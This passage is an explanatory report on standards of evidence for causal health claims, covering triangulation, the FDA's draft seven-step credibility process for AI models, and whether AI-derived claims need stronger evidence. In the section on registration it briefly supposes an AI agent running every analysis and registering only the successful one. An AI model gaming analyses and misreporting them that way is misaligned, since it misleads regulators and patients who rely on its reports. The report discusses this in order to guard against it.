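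A study's value depends on what other studies are available. Pearce gives the example of research on pesticides and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, which compared patients' past exposure with that of people who did not have the disease. People with lymphoma may search their memories harder than healthy people do, so a comparison with the general population tends to exaggerate the risk. People with other cancers have the same motivation to remember, but pesticides may have caused some of their cancers too, so a comparison with them tends to understate the risk. Both studies could lose points for bias under a scoring system, but they are useful together because the true risk probably lies between their estimates.

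A fixed ranking of study designs can also mislead. Pearce describes MRFIT, a large randomised trial of a heart disease prevention programme that included help to stop smoking. Lung cancer was slightly more common in the group that received the programme. Many people in the comparison group had changed their habits too, which weakened the comparison. When investigators ignored the random assignment and looked at who had stopped smoking, the benefit was similar to that in observational studies. Under a rule that always put trials first, MRFIT would have counted as evidence against the benefits of stopping smoking.

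Biases are also hard to measure. Amy Berrington de González described a review of low-dose radiation and cancer in which the reviewers could usually tell which way a bias would push a study's result, but found the size of the effect much harder to judge. Published papers rarely contained the necessary information. The work took a long time and required a very large team.

According to the National Academies, panelists broadly opposed formalising triangulation soon and called for more expert judgement. David Savitz warned that people could use triangulation to argue for or against any claim, giving mere opinions a "sheen of credibility". Boogaard worried about assessments that never reach a conclusion. Berrington de González disagreed with the majority and wanted a more formal framework, though not a checklist.

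Pearce also opposes scoring systems but acknowledged why committees like them. Regulators face pressure from many sides and need a record of how they reached a decision. Expert judgement is more flexible, but outsiders may find it hard to tell a careful judgement from a convenient one. Roel Vermeulen suggested a compromise in which experts plan their evaluation in detail before they see the data and then give arguments that others can verify. This would make it harder to move the threshold after seeing the results, though it would not produce a universal threshold.

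### Rules for the credibility of AI models

In FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the agency proposed a seven-step process for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality:

1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and what other evidence will contribute.
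3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Risk depends on the model's influence on the decision and on the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose. Its influence and the consequences are both high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A mistake could have serious consequences, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the model has little influence and the risk is medium.

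Higher-risk models need stricter tests and more documentation. If a model falls short, the company can test it more rigorously, add development data, introduce safeguards, change the modelling approach or stop using it for that purpose. The company can also reduce the model's influence by adding other kinds of evidence. Like triangulation, this helps only if the other evidence doesn't contain the same error.

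The process assesses whether a model is good enough for a particular job, but it doesn't set a threshold for accepting a causal claim. Suppose a company uses a language model to extract patients' frailty from clinical notes, and the model agrees with expert reviewers 95% of the time. The FDA might reasonably accept it for measuring frailty. But if richer patients are more likely to get the drug and the notes don't record income, the company's estimate of the drug's effect could still be badly wrong.

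The gap is wider when an AI agent produces the effect estimate itself. Many of the performance measures in the FDA draft, such as sensitivity and specificity, compare a model's output with a known answer, but nobody can observe the true causal effect in a patient database. Investigators can test the agent on questions that trials have answered, but its accuracy there may not carry over to a new question.

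The draft also excludes drug discovery. An AI system that searches health records for promising new uses of old drugs may therefore fall outside it until a company uses the results to support a regulatory decision.

### Where the AI rules stand

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes the 2025 document as a draft. The same page lists ten principles of good AI practice that the agency developed with the European Medicines Agency and published in January 2026. Henderson notes in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that these principles are not binding and that the FDA judges AI-generated evidence by its context of use instead of a single fixed standard.

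Departures at the FDA have made the timetable less certain. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had left, although the acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. RAPS reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the agency's drug centre planned further guidance on AI. The FDA now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order, and in November it described a regulatory framework for the technology as a key priority (FDA, 2026).

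FDA officials said at a conference that a growing number of company submissions use both AI and data from ordinary care, according to *DIA*, RAPS's report on the meeting.

### Whether AI-derived claims need a higher bar

One view is that every causal claim should meet the same standard of evidence. Who wrote the code doesn't change whether a drug causes kidney failure, or the harm and benefit of acting on the claim. Demanding stronger evidence for AI-derived claims could also delay beneficial action. Suppose an AI-derived claim about the painkiller has a 0.5 probability of being true. Acting has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, and a regulator who insisted on a probability of 0.8 would lose that value while waiting.

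People often try to hold claims to the same standard by asking for the same p-value, but the same p-value can mean very different things. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, a positive result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16.

| Source of the claim | Probability before the study | After one positive study | After two with independent errors |
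|---|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis with some prior support | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| A search of 1,000 possible effects, 20 of them real | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

If the threshold for acting is 0.8, the hypothesis with prior support reaches it after one positive study. The result from the search starts further below the threshold, so it needs a second positive study.

Searches that are easy to run create another problem, because the action threshold treats each decision separately. Suppose an AI system issues 1,000 warnings, each with a probability of 0.1 of being right, and H is 1 and B is 10. Acting on all of them would produce benefits of 1,000 and harms of 900. But if doctors grew so tired of warnings that they handled the correct ones less well, reducing B to 8, the benefits would fall to 800, less than the harms.

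A second view is that AI-derived claims should require stronger evidence than other claims, at least until researchers know more about how these systems fail. A human team's mistake with a diagnosis code usually affects one study, whereas a widely used model could misread the same code in thousands. The FDA draft on effectiveness is partly similar, in that the agency may require a stricter significance level when a drug had little prior support.

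The number of hypotheses tested and the AI system's measured error rate are better reasons to ask for more evidence than the label "AI-derived". That label applies both to a trial emulation in which a model extracted one well-checked variable and to an unsupervised search for any striking association. Testing 1,000 hypotheses creates the same false positives whether a person or a machine does it. Requiring more evidence whenever AI was involved would also give investigators a reason to hide its use, which would make errors harder to find.

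A third approach is to regulate how people produce the claims, by requiring registration, audit trails and calibration. At the National Academies workshop, Deborah Lawlor supported registering observational studies, though not specifically for AI. She also favoured publishing analysis plans before investigators get the data, but acknowledged that this could slow research. Publishing the plan first is important with AI because an agent could run every analysis in an afternoon and register the successful one afterwards. An organisation that holds health records could prevent this by releasing data only after the plan is public and keeping its own log of every analysis.

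Registering a study and saving its code don't remove confounding, so an investigator could do both and still get the wrong answer. These steps might even make the result look more trustworthy than it is, which was Savitz's worry about triangulation. Strict rules would also favour large companies over small research groups, and they would be excessive for someone who only wants ideas for the next experiment.

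Calibration is the most useful of these requirements for deciding whether to believe a claim, because it can directly change the estimated probability. If negative controls show that a system's false-positive rate is 35% instead of 5%, a positive result multiplies the odds by about 2.3 instead of 16. A hypothesis with a starting probability of 0.20 reaches only 0.36 after one such positive study. An audit trail shows how many other hypotheses the system tested, and so how low the starting probability should be.

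These measures let us hold human and AI-derived claims to the same threshold while requiring more evidence when the search was wide or the error rate high. They don't determine what the threshold should be, because a patient with a fatal disease and a healthy person considering a preventive drug can agree on the probability that a treatment works and still make different choices.
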